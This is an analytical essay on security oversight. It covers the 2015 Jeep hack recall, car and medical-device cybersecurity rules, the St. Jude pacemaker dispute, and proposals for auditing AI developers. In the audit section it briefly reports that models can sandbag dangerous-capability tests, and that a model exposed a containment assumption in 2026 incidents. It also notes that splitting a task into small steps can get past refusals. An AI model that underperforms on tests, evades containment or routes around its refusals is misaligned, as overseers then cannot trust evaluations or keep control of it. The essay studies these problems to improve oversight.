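US carmakers must give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency, a written account of each recall, which NHTSA publishes. The chronology submitted by Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US (2015), is therefore public. The table adds two dates to it. Miller gave one in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, and the other comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice that opened the agency's inquiry.

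| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside tester finds the flaw, and the radio's supplier starts work on a fix |
| July 2014 | Fiat Chrysler begins to build the main improvements into new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek first contact the company |
| July 15, 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA, and plans a service bulletin and letters to customers |
| July 16 | It releases a software update |
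| July 20 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| July 21 | Wired publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| July 23 | Fiat Chrysler files the recall but denies that the flaw is a defect |

Carmakers have five days to notify NHTSA once they discover a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Fiat Chrysler argued that this flaw was not legally a safety defect, so the five days had never started. It said it was recalling the vehicles out of "an abundance of caution". A deadline like this has little effect on a company that has decided it has nothing to report. The state laws on AI incidents have the same weakness, because the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets the definition.

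The defence was partly fair. A company spokesman said that before July 2015 nobody had known exactly how someone could take control of the vehicle, and a tester who finds a security flaw hasn't shown that an intruder can use it to reach the steering. But Fiat Chrysler thought the flaw worth fixing in the cars it was still building, and owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited a year longer for the same improvements.

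Fiat Chrysler also described the danger misleadingly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), FCA US wrote that exploiting the flaw had required "extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a subject vehicle" and a long time to write the code. Miller (2019) wrote in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that the pair could have attacked any of 1.4 million vehicles from a living room. Both statements can be true, because the researchers needed a car to practise on but didn't need to be near the car they attacked.

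### Counting the repairs

The most important repair required nothing from the owners. Sprint, the mobile network that connected the radios, blocked remote access to a communications port that had been open by mistake. After testing the change in one market, Sprint made it nationwide in a day. The recall addressed the remaining risks, mainly from short-range wireless connections. Fiat Chrysler mailed each owner a USB stick with new software, and dealers would install it free.

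Carmakers then have to report how many vehicles they have repaired. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives these totals:

| Quarter | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| October–December 2015 | 967,732 | 68% |
| April–June 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July–September 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| January–March 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

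The last figure probably overstates how many owners installed the software. "Remedied" includes vehicles that were inspected and needed no repair, as well as vehicles returned to inventory, and Fiat Chrysler did not explain the jump of 225,000 in the third quarter of 2016. Even so, a legislator could track the repair's progress each quarter without understanding the flaw.

The day after the recall, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether Fiat Chrysler had recalled the right vehicles, whether the remedy worked, and whether the supplier, Harman, had sold similar radios to other carmakers. The recall already covered about a million more vehicles than the company had first identified as needing the update, according to Carrier Management (2015). In August, Fiat Chrysler added 7,810 Jeep Renegades.

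### Why officials acted this time

NHTSA had already learned of a hackable car in 2010, when university researchers privately told the agency and General Motors that they had broken into a 2009 Chevy Impala and could control nearly everything except the steering. GM took almost five years to fix the flaw, according to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control*. Earlier reports of the research had obscured the car's brand, according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*, so owners did not know they had reason to complain, and legislators did not know which company to question.

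In 2013 Miller and Valasek published a detailed account of how they took control of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape with a laptop plugged into each car. Miller told Scientific American that the manufacturers "blew us off because they said we required physical access".

The Jeep demonstration was much harder to dismiss. Anyone could watch the video, and the researchers named the maker. The car was an ordinary, unmodified Jeep, and Miller later wrote that they had successfully attacked it hundreds of times. Neither worked for Fiat Chrysler or a competitor at the time. They did have something to gain, because they were about to present the work at a conference and Valasek's employer sold security advice. By August 2025, when they gave the talk *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek 2025), both worked for General Motors. But viewers didn't have to trust them, because seeing a driver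 lose control of the car was enough to refute the claim that nobody could do this remotely.

The comparison with GM is imperfect, though. An inspector general had criticised NHTSA in 2015 for responding too slowly to ordinary defects, so the agency had a reason to look tough. Fiat Chrysler was in a weak position to resist because it was about to accept a $105 million penalty for mishandling 23 earlier recalls, and the US Department of Transportation required it to pay for an independent monitor of its recalls for three years. NHTSA also received the researchers' written report the day before the article appeared, so we can't tell from the dates whether the report or the publicity mattered more. The publicity probably explains the speed, since a private report in 2010 had not led to a quick repair.

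### Possible, but how common?

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often anyone carries it out. Fiat Chrysler stressed that it knew of no real case, and NHTSA had no complaints on file when it opened its inquiry. The agency later found 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them received after the Wired article, according to *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a copy of the agency's closing summary. Most of the reports were about radios, navigation or air conditioning. NHTSA could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the problems, and it closed the case in January 2016, as Associated Press' *Feds* (2016) reported.

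The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody had tried. Miller wrote that the attack left almost no forensic evidence, and that the Jeep never reported a problem to Chrysler through hundreds of attacks. Suppose criminals had tampered with five cars, and each case had a 2% chance of being confirmed. The chance of no confirmed cases would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%. With no tampering it would be 100%, which is only about 1.1 times as high. The lack of confirmed cases is much stronger evidence against a mass attack, because people would have noticed thousands of Jeeps stopping at once.

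Officials didn't need a precise frequency because the remedy was cheap. If the USB sticks and postage cost $20 a vehicle, the recall cost about $28 million. The Transportation Department then valued preventing a death at a little over $9 million, so the recall would be worthwhile if it prevented three deaths. It was easy to believe that it would while anyone with the method could still reach the 1.4 million cars remotely. After Sprint blocked that access, the recall was much less likely to prevent three deaths and became more like insurance.

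Owners could also keep driving while they waited for the update. When US officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, every customer lost access, so the officials needed better evidence that the danger was serious.

### Voluntary guidance and a compulsory certificate

On the day the Wired article appeared, Markey and Sen. Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal security standards for cars and a rating that buyers could understand. Congress didn't pass it. NHTSA instead published guidance in 2016, which it updated in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). The guidance is still voluntary.

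Several of the 38 companies, groups and individuals who commented on the draft wanted more specific wording. NHTSA accepted some suggestions but declined to define terms such as "end-of-life" and "state of the art", partly for the sensible reason that a definition might seem to limit a carmaker's duty to report safety defects. But it also softened "standards" for suppliers to "expectations", and ruled retrieving forensic data outside the document's scope, although investigators of suspected hacking need that data. A carmaker can't fail a test against guidance like this, so an overseer learns very little from its promise to follow it.

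UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), written through a United Nations commission, requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system before it can get approval to sell a new type of vehicle. The European Union made the rule compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. The United States doesn't use it.

The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it at any time. The carmaker must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. Before approving a vehicle, the authority or its technical service checks the carmaker's documents and tests a vehicle, alone or with the carmaker. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker hasn't provided enough information.

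The regulation is stricter than SOC 2 because it lists threats that every maker must consider, including "superfluous internet ports left open", the kind of mistake Fiat Chrysler made. Because countries in the scheme recognise one another's approvals, a maker could look for a lenient authority. To discourage this, each authority must tell the others how it judges compliance, and they can object.

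Testing is the weak point, because authorities test a sample of the defences and concentrate on the risks that the maker's own assessment rated high. They can look at other risks, but they are least likely to test for a flaw that the maker underestimated. Fiat Chrysler's committee, for example, decided that the flaw in the company's cars wasn't a defect.

The regulation's best-documented effect so far is that carmakers have stopped selling some older models in Europe. Volkswagen dropped the Up and the T6.1 van, and its brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, blamed the cost of new electronics, according to DW. S&P Global Mobility examined nine models that the press had linked to the regulation and confirmed the link for only five, all of them Porsches or Audis. It estimated that adapting even a small car with few features would cost more than $1 million.

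These withdrawals show that the rule is expensive to meet, but not that it makes cars harder to hack. A maker will pay to update a popular car and drop one that is near the end of its production run, so whether a model is withdrawn depends partly on its remaining sales rather than its security. Porsche could keep selling the withdrawn models in other countries, and The Drive reports that two limited-production versions could stay on sale in Europe because so few existed.

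### When the flaw is on the company's servers

In June 2024, the researcher Sam Curry and three colleagues found they could unlock, start and track most Kias made after 2013 if they knew the car's number plate. Kia fixed the problem in August, and the researchers published their findings in September. That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found they could do much the same to Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and could see a year of each car's location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day.

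Neither company had to recall a car, because the flaws were in the websites and servers that controlled the cars. Owners were safe as soon as the company made the repair. But without a recall, there was no official chronology, no count of repairs and no NHTSA inquiry into the remedy. The public knows about these flaws mainly because the researchers wrote about them.

Miller complained in 2019 that few other groups were doing this kind of research, and that nobody outside the companies knew which carmakers could detect strange behaviour inside their vehicles. Markey had asked the carmakers about such detection in 2013.

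### Judging the supplier and not the part

The United States adopted a binding rule in January 2025, but it restricts technology based on who made it, not how secure it is. The Commerce Department banned certain software in connected and self-driving cars if the supplier has sufficient ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on the hardware that connects cars to networks starts with model year 2030. Importers and manufacturers must declare that they comply, and can apply for exceptions.

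The Commerce Department was worried that Chinese law can compel companies to help the state. Testing would do little to address this, because a modern car contains tens of millions of lines of code and a supplier that passed a test in March could send out a harmful update in April. The rule exempts software that a Chinese supplier produced before March 17, 2026, provided that no such supplier maintains or changes it afterwards. That exemption makes sense if the main danger is Chinese control of future updates.

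A lay official can apply a rule like this, because ownership is easier to establish than security. It may be reasonable protection against deliberate sabotage, but it does nothing about carelessness. Harman, which supplied the Jeep radios, was an American company, and the Kia and Subaru flaws had nothing to do with Chinese or Russian suppliers. A ban on Chinese AI models would involve the same trade-off, and would not show whether an American developer's safeguards work.

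### From cars to AI models

The most useful part of the Jeep recall for AI would be its chronology. Regulators need no technical skill to ask when a company learned of a flaw, who found it, which customers got the repair first and when the regulator heard. A reporting law could also avoid Fiat Chrysler's argument about defects by counting the deadline from when a company begins work on a fix, as Fiat Chrysler's supplier did in January 2014. AI developers repair small jailbreaks constantly, so the law would need a minimum severity to keep regulators from receiving more reports than they could handle.

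Public demonstrations are harder to transfer to AI. Anyone can understand the danger when a hacked Jeep ends up in a ditch, but to most legislators a page of dangerous chemistry looks much like a page from a textbook. That is why the comparison with weaker models mattered so much in the dispute over Fable 5. A committee could ask for demonstrations whose results it can judge, such as a researcher making an AI agent spend money from a test account.

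The recall system also depends on the product staying the same. NHTSA could examine the same radios that Miller and Valasek had attacked, but an AI developer may replace a model's filters within weeks. An investigator would need the developer to keep a working copy of each version it released, along with its safeguards. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to report every modification that affects security performance. A similar rule for AI would require almost continuous reports from a developer that retrains its filters this often.

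When a model runs on the developer's own computers, a repair reaches every customer at once, as Sprint's did. If the weights are free to download, the developer has no list of everyone who copied them and no way to make those people install an update, whereas Fiat Chrysler could write to the owners of 1.4 million vehicles.

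## What do medical device rules teach?

US car regulators usually learn of a security flaw after people have bought the car. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also block the sale of a medical device until its maker supplies evidence about its security. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA specific power to demand that evidence, six years after a public dispute over whether hackers could attack implanted heart devices.

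### The St. Jude dispute

On August 25, 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec published a report claiming that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, for example by draining their batteries. Muddy Waters disclosed that it had shorted St. Jude's shares, so it would profit if the price fell. MedSec had brought it the research three months earlier and would receive a fee and a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016). The shares fell by as much as 10% on the day the report came out. St. Jude also had a lot at stake, because it was about to sell itself to Abbott for $25 billion and Muddy Waters thought the report could stop the deal, as Fortune (2017) reported.

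The two sides then argued in front of investors and patients who had no way to test a heart implant. St. Jude published a rebuttal the next day. Muddy Waters called most of it "fluff" and published a "credibility assessment". Hedge Fund Alpha's *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* (2016) reproduces the assessment, in which an unnamed former CIA officer searched the rebuttal's wording for signs of deception. Lay readers can follow such an analysis, but it is almost no evidence about the devices, because companies also write evasive press releases about sound products. St. Jude replied that a video offered as proof of a crash really showed a security feature, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*, and sued both firms for defamation.

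On August 30, researchers at the University of Michigan weakened part of the accusation. The report included a screenshot of error messages as proof that MedSec had crashed a defibrillator, an implant that shocks the heart back into rhythm. The Michigan team got the same messages from a new, working defibrillator by leaving its wires unconnected. The messages would appear with or without an attack, so the screenshot had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

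University of Michigan researchers examined a report on hacking St. Jude pacemakers and found its evidence inconclusive. "We're not saying the report is false. We're saying it's inconclusive," said Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, in the university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). Fu had co-founded a medical device security company, but the team had no financial ties to either side. St. Jude cited the findings in its lawsuit, and the press reported them under headlines such as Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016). A hurried reader could have concluded that the devices were secure, which the researchers had not said.

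That autumn, Muddy Waters' lawyers hired a team of experts through the security firm Bishop Fox to check MedSec's most serious claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who was on the team, described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* (Cryptography Engineering). St. Jude gave patients a bedside transmitter that collected data from the implant. MedSec had altered one so that it could order a defibrillator to deliver a shock, and the team confirmed the shocks with a meter. The team then took less than three hours to alter a second transmitter and send commands from several feet away. Used transmitters cost less than $30 on eBay.

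Green explained that the implant barely checked who was sending it commands. Each command was supposed to include a short code, but the implant also accepted one fixed "universal key" in place of the right code. Anyone who learned that key could control any implant that accepted it.

On January 9, 2017, after Abbott had bought St. Jude, the FDA confirmed vulnerabilities in the transmitter and in St. Jude's wireless heart devices. A government notice, CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory*, credited MedSec with finding that an attacker could get in the middle of the transmitter's communications. It also reported that St. Jude had confirmed and fixed the flaw, and that outside researchers had checked the fix.

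A larger repair followed on August 23, 2017, when the FDA approved new built-in software for six pacemaker models. Doctors had implanted about 465,000 of these devices in US patients. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA 2017). SC Magazine reported that updated pacemakers require authorisation from any device that tries to communicate with them.

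### What an interested accuser's evidence is worth

Muddy Waters, a short seller, stood to gain from an alarming report whether or not the devices were dangerous, so the report alone was weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short seller would publish 90% of the time if the flaw were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the report raises an undecided reader's confidence that the flaw is real from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that a second team has a 95% chance of repeating the attack if the flaw is real, and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting success if it isn't. If that team reports success, the reader's confidence rises to about 97%.

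Muddy Waters' side paid for the second team too. But a false result would have been risky, because the team published its methods and St. Jude, which was already suing, could have repeated the same steps.

Evidence from an accuser who stands to gain is probably more reliable on whether a flaw exists than on how serious it is. Inventing a flaw is risky because someone may check, but exaggerating one is much harder to disprove. The FDA agreed that the flaws were real, but concluded that the benefits of using the transmitter outweighed the risk and advised against removing the pacemakers. It knew of no patient harmed by a hacker. Michigan's researchers also thought that patients were far safer with the implants than without them.

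MedSec's pay also depended on the share price, which moved within hours, long before anyone had checked the report. MedSec could therefore profit from a claim that later proved false. If its pay had depended on the FDA confirming the flaw, it would have had less reason to publish a doubtful screenshot.

Researchers and ethicists criticised MedSec for working with a short seller. But companies don't always fix flaws quickly when researchers report them privately. General Motors took almost five years to fix a flaw that researchers reported in 2010, while St. Jude had a fix for its transmitter in under five months. One comparison can't show that publicity made St. Jude faster, but an overseer shouldn't ignore a report just because its author profits from it.

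The FDA also separated two decisions that are easy to confuse. It first worked out whether the flaws were real, then decided that patients should keep using the devices while the company repaired them. US officials acted on both questions in a single day when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### What a manufacturer has to submit

The FDA had published advice on security evidence since 2014, but manufacturers didn't have to follow it. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on March 29, 2023, made some of the evidence compulsory. It applies to new applications for any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a USB port as a way to connect. According to *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023), security was to join the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist that October. Staff can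 use this checklist to turn an application away before reviewing it in detail.

The law, U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale, a list of the device's software components, and processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, including updates. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives more detailed recommendations, adding a threat model and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. A manufacturer can use a different approach if it still satisfies the law. The February 2026 version made only minor changes, mainly to match new rules on quality management.

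St. Jude's implants reached the market before section 524B, but they help to show what each document is for.

A medical device's threat model has to cover the whole system around the device, and the FDA wants the model's assumptions in writing. For example, it recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can change, block or repeat messages. It also wants to know how an attack could harm many patients at once. St. Jude would have had to explain how an implant checks that a command comes from a doctor. Green points out that passwords are a poor solution because emergency room staff may need to control the implant quickly. Many makers instead require someone to hold a device within inches of the patient's chest before the implant will accept commands from further away. A lay official could ask how close a stranger has to get to control the implant, and St. Jude's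 honest answer would have been several feet.

The software list names every component, including those the manufacturer bought or got free. The FDA also asks whether each supplier still maintains its component, when that support will end, and which flaws are already known. Without touching the device, a reviewer can compare the list with the US government's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component years later, hospitals can use the list to find the affected devices.

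The FDA wants a penetration-test report to give the testers' expertise, their independence from the device's designers, and the scope, length, methods and results of the test. It also wants the manufacturer's reasons for leaving any problem unfixed and, if the manufacturer hired an outside firm, that firm's original report. OpenAI, by contrast, described UK AISI's jailbreak tests in its own words. The FDA's list also has gaps, because it sets no minimum length for a test and lets manufacturers decide when they need outside testers.

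The plan for flaws found after sale names the people responsible and explains how often they will look for flaws, how quickly they will release updates and how they will tell customers. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers record three figures and submit them when available: the percentage of known flaws they have fixed, the time from finding a flaw to releasing a fix, and the time from releasing a fix to installing it on every device. A lay reader can understand all three. If an update requires hundreds of thousands of clinic visits, as the pacemaker update did, installation will take a long time, and the company ought to know that before it sells the device.

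### How a list exposes what is missing

A fixed list of required information lets regulators see what a company has left out, even if the reason is unclear. The FDA asks manufacturers for a written justification if they can't supply some details about their software components, and for an explanation if a diagram of how the system works is missing. A written explanation is more useful than silence because a reviewer can challenge it and the company may have to defend it later.

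A file can be complete and still be bad, like the near-identical audit reports in the Delve leak. So the FDA needs reviewers who can judge the content as well as staff who can check that nothing is missing.

The guidance gives an example of such a judgement. Many devices reach the market because the FDA accepts that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. Suppose a company applies to sell alarm software for a nurses' station, and the software lacks the encryption it needs against a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more test data. If the data is inadequate, the agency would probably rule that the software isn't equivalent to the older product, because nurses rely on accurate alarms.

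The FDA accepts in its guidance that no device can be completely secure, and that past incidents can't be used to calculate how likely an attack is. Manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit each flaw, and either assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption. If a penetration tester managed to exploit a flaw, the FDA expects exploiting it to become easier as the device ages. This standard is more workable than the one officials reportedly set for Anthropic in June 2026, which required safeguards that nobody could bypass.

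### Has it made devices safer?

There is little evidence on whether the FDA's new power stops weak devices or mostly produces paperwork. The agency does not appear to have published how many applications it has refused or sent back because of security. It could partly answer the question by publishing those numbers each year, along with average repair times for devices approved before and after the law.

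Counting attacks wouldn't help much in judging the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023) that the available data on hospital incidents did not show that attackers commonly got in through device flaws. If attackers rarely used such flaws before the law, a low number of attacks afterwards can't show that it worked. The health department still considers devices a serious concern, partly because an attacker who gets into one may be able to reach others on the hospital's network.

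The law's clearest weakness is that it applies when a manufacturer submits an application, but hospitals keep equipment for a long time. *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO*, in Healthcare IT News, quotes GAO's example of an MRI scanner that is still in use decades after approval and whose maker no longer updates it. The FDA doesn't regulate how hospitals use or maintain such machines. It can act against a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous flaw in an older device, but that power is of little use if the manufacturer has closed or can no longer update the software. In 2023, FDA officials told GAO that they had not yet identified a need for more authority.

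### The Illumina settlement

Overseers can also act on a false security statement after the sale, without waiting for a breach. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had misled US government buyers about its security. In *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk*, Dunn, Florence and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Skadden say they believe this was the first settlement of its kind with a medical device manufacturer.

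Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, began the case in September 2023 by suing under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when a company has made false claims for public money, and gives them a share of what the government recovers. Lenore alleged that ordinary users of Illumina's systems could reach and alter confidential patient data, that the company had written login details into its software, and that managers had suppressed employees' warnings.

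In its *Settlement Agreement* with Illumina, the Justice Department alleged that the company sold machines with vulnerable software between February 2016 and September 2023, lacked an adequate security programme, and falsely stated that the software followed international and US security standards. The department argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". This approach is useful for overseers because nobody had to prove that a hacker had got in. Prosecutors could compare the company's statements about its security work with the work it had done.

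Illumina denies the allegations in the agreement, and the Justice Department said that nobody had determined liability. A spokesperson told *The Record* that Illumina settled to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit, and that the allegations "related to software issues" it had fixed for customers between 2022 and 2024 (The Record's *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses*). That comes close to conceding that the software had problems, but not that the company lied about them. A settlement is moderate evidence of wrongdoing at best, since innocent companies sometimes pay to end a case, though few would pay $9.8 million to end a plainly baseless one.

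Lenore also profited from her accusation, receiving $1.9 million. But MedSec could profit as soon as the share price fell, whereas Lenore was paid nearly two years after she sued, and only after the government had looked into her claims and recovered money. She had also worked inside the company. A penetration tester can find login details in a program, but only an insider is likely to know whether managers ignored warnings about them.

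### What carries over to AI models

An AI regulator could borrow much of the FDA's list.

| What the FDA asks for | An equivalent for an AI developer | A gap that a lay overseer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model with written assumptions | The attacker each claim covers, and what the developer assumes about its test environments | "Test machines can't reach the internet", with no record that anyone checked |
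| List of software components | List of outside firms that handle the models, their weights or their tests | A contractor or test supplier missing from the list |
| Original penetration-test reports | Full red-team reports, in confidence | No hours, access or success rate |
| Plan and repair times after sale | Time from a jailbreak report to a tested fix | No figures, or figures only for the quickest repairs |

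The assumption in the top row failed in Anthropic's 2026 containment incidents. If Anthropic and its supplier had been required to write it down and attach a test, one of them might have found the misunderstanding before a model exposed it.

The FDA's experience is harder to copy. It had been issuing advice on device security for more than eight years before section 524B took effect, and it drew on its reviews of applications to write the current guidance. Even so, it took more than four months to confirm the St. Jude flaws publicly. CAISI, by comparison, had no permanent director in August 2026. A new AI regulator could start checking whether files were complete almost immediately, but it would need much longer to learn which threat models were good. Until then, developers could satisfy it with well-written documents.

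The FDA can also ask for less evidence about changes that probably don't affect security, such as a different sterilisation method, than about those that may, such as a new wireless connection. Changes to an AI model are hard to sort this way, because retraining a model to write better code may also make it better at hacking. Comparing a new model with an older one is also less reassuring than comparing two devices, since a developer usually releases a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't.

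Medical devices and AI models also differ in who the attacker is. Hospitals and patients want a pacemaker to be secure, so the FDA can let a manufacturer pass some of the work to them, for example by telling a hospital how to set up its network. The same approach could work for a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and wants to protect the weights, but it can't work for jailbreaks, because the customer is the one trying to get past the safeguards and has no reason to follow instructions for protecting them.

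## What would an independent audit of an AI developer have to include?

The FDA can judge a manufacturer's security file because it employs people who understand pacemakers. Few governments have enough staff to do the same for AI developers. Private auditors could do this work by examining a company's confidential information and publishing their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a detailed system in which auditors would check a developer's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, such as Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the testing company UL Solutions. But the proposal also includes measures that auditors might not welcome, such as an oversight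 body that could take away their credentials.

### Why one model is not enough

An auditor who assesses one product correctly can still be wrong about the company, because a developer runs many systems, including unreleased models, special versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The best-known system may also behave better than the others. An audit of Anthropic's public products, for example, would have missed its contractors' unfiltered traffic.

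Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when a program splits the task into small steps and sends them to the model one at a time.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for how its hardware is used may have lost track of what it is training, or may be hiding something. Interviews with staff show who wrote a document and under what pressure, which helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

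### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What a layperson may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Can query several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and read a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system |
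| AAL-2, moderate | Adds a partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Several months or more | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Everything, including internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company is unlikely to be hiding a serious problem |
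| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Continuous | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography | Even a company determined to cheat would probably have been caught |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, though it wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. At AAL-2 the auditor starts to rely mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a company that published only its favourable results, and checks that the model examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for every leading developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January they guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, since AAL-4 needs technology that nobody has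 yet used at this scale.

Audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, are much better at catching carelessness than deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of developers are sound, 25% are careless and 5% are deceiving their auditors. A sound developer passes either audit 95% of the time. A careless one passes AAL-1 50% of the time and AAL-2 15% of the time. A deceiving one passes AAL-1 95% of the time and AAL-2 80% of the time. The table gives the chance that a developer is of each kind.

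| | Before the audit | After passing AAL-1 | After passing AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 79% | 90% |
| Careless | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Deceiving | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The stricter audit removes most of the doubt about whether a developer was careless but almost none about whether it was deceptive, so a legislator who suspects fraud needs a different kind of audit. The stricter audit is still enough for many purposes, because carelessness explains most of the failures that AI developers admitted in 2026.

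### What it takes to catch a lie

The easiest way for a dishonest company to mislead an auditor is to choose what the auditor sees. If 1% of the records show a violation, an auditor who picks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, but 300 records that the company picked may contain none. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators began with transcripts that the company had selected.

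Random sampling won't find a project that the company has left out of its records entirely. To find such projects, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking how a company has used its computing power and looking for gaps. Suppose a developer's chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in a year, and its records account for 95% of them. The unexplained 5% is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of what a bill in Congress sets as the threshold for a frontier model, its term for the most advanced systems. The auditor could rule out a secret frontier model trained from scratch that year, but not a much smaller run that removed the safeguards from an existing model. Detecting that run would take near-complete records that the company can't alter.

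At AAL-4, chips would produce cryptographic proof of what software they had run, and inspectors would take some apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. Several separately chosen audit teams would work independently. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to arms control and think it may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

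One of their rules would be easy to adopt and would help at any level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would be better off refusing than cooperating.

A model's test results may also mislead an auditor. A model can deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also do well on a test only because the company trained it on the questions. Auditors can check for the second problem by planting distinctive text in their questions and later testing whether a new model recognises it.

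### How outsiders can see secrets

The quality of an audit is limited by the access auditors get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three parts of access that press releases tend to combine: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper defines three access levels, which describe what a tester gets, not how far to trust the result.

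- Access level 1 is black-box access. Testers send the model requests and read its answers, with little background information. It may be enough for a minor update.
- Access level 2 is grey-box access. Testers also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- Access level 3 is white-box access. Testers can examine everything inside the model and retrain it, with comprehensive information. It suits a radical jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test.

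The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues think their levels of access match the code's different standards of appropriateness.

More access mainly reduces the risk of missing something. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a particular dangerous reply. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A grey-box tester who can see the model's probabilities for each possible next word can read the figure directly. But testers can also use those probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which competitors would like to know.

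Other leaks could be worse. A tester who has studied a company's filters knows how to get around them, and a tester with access to an unfiltered model could use it for a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Other industries have ways to protect secrets that outsiders need to see. In a merger, a small "clean team" reads the rival's secrets and stays out of any decision where knowing them would be an advantage. An AI developer could let auditors read documents in a supervised room, give them accounts that expire, and log everything they open. It could also let them run approved analyses on the model without being able to copy its weights. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested software that lets each side keep its secrets from the other, though only on small systems that no customer used. Auditors also need to keep their test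 questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risk of leaks. That seems right for documents and supervised tests, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers. The conclusion is less certain for white-box access to the most capable models, where one leak could give the weights to a criminal or a foreign state.

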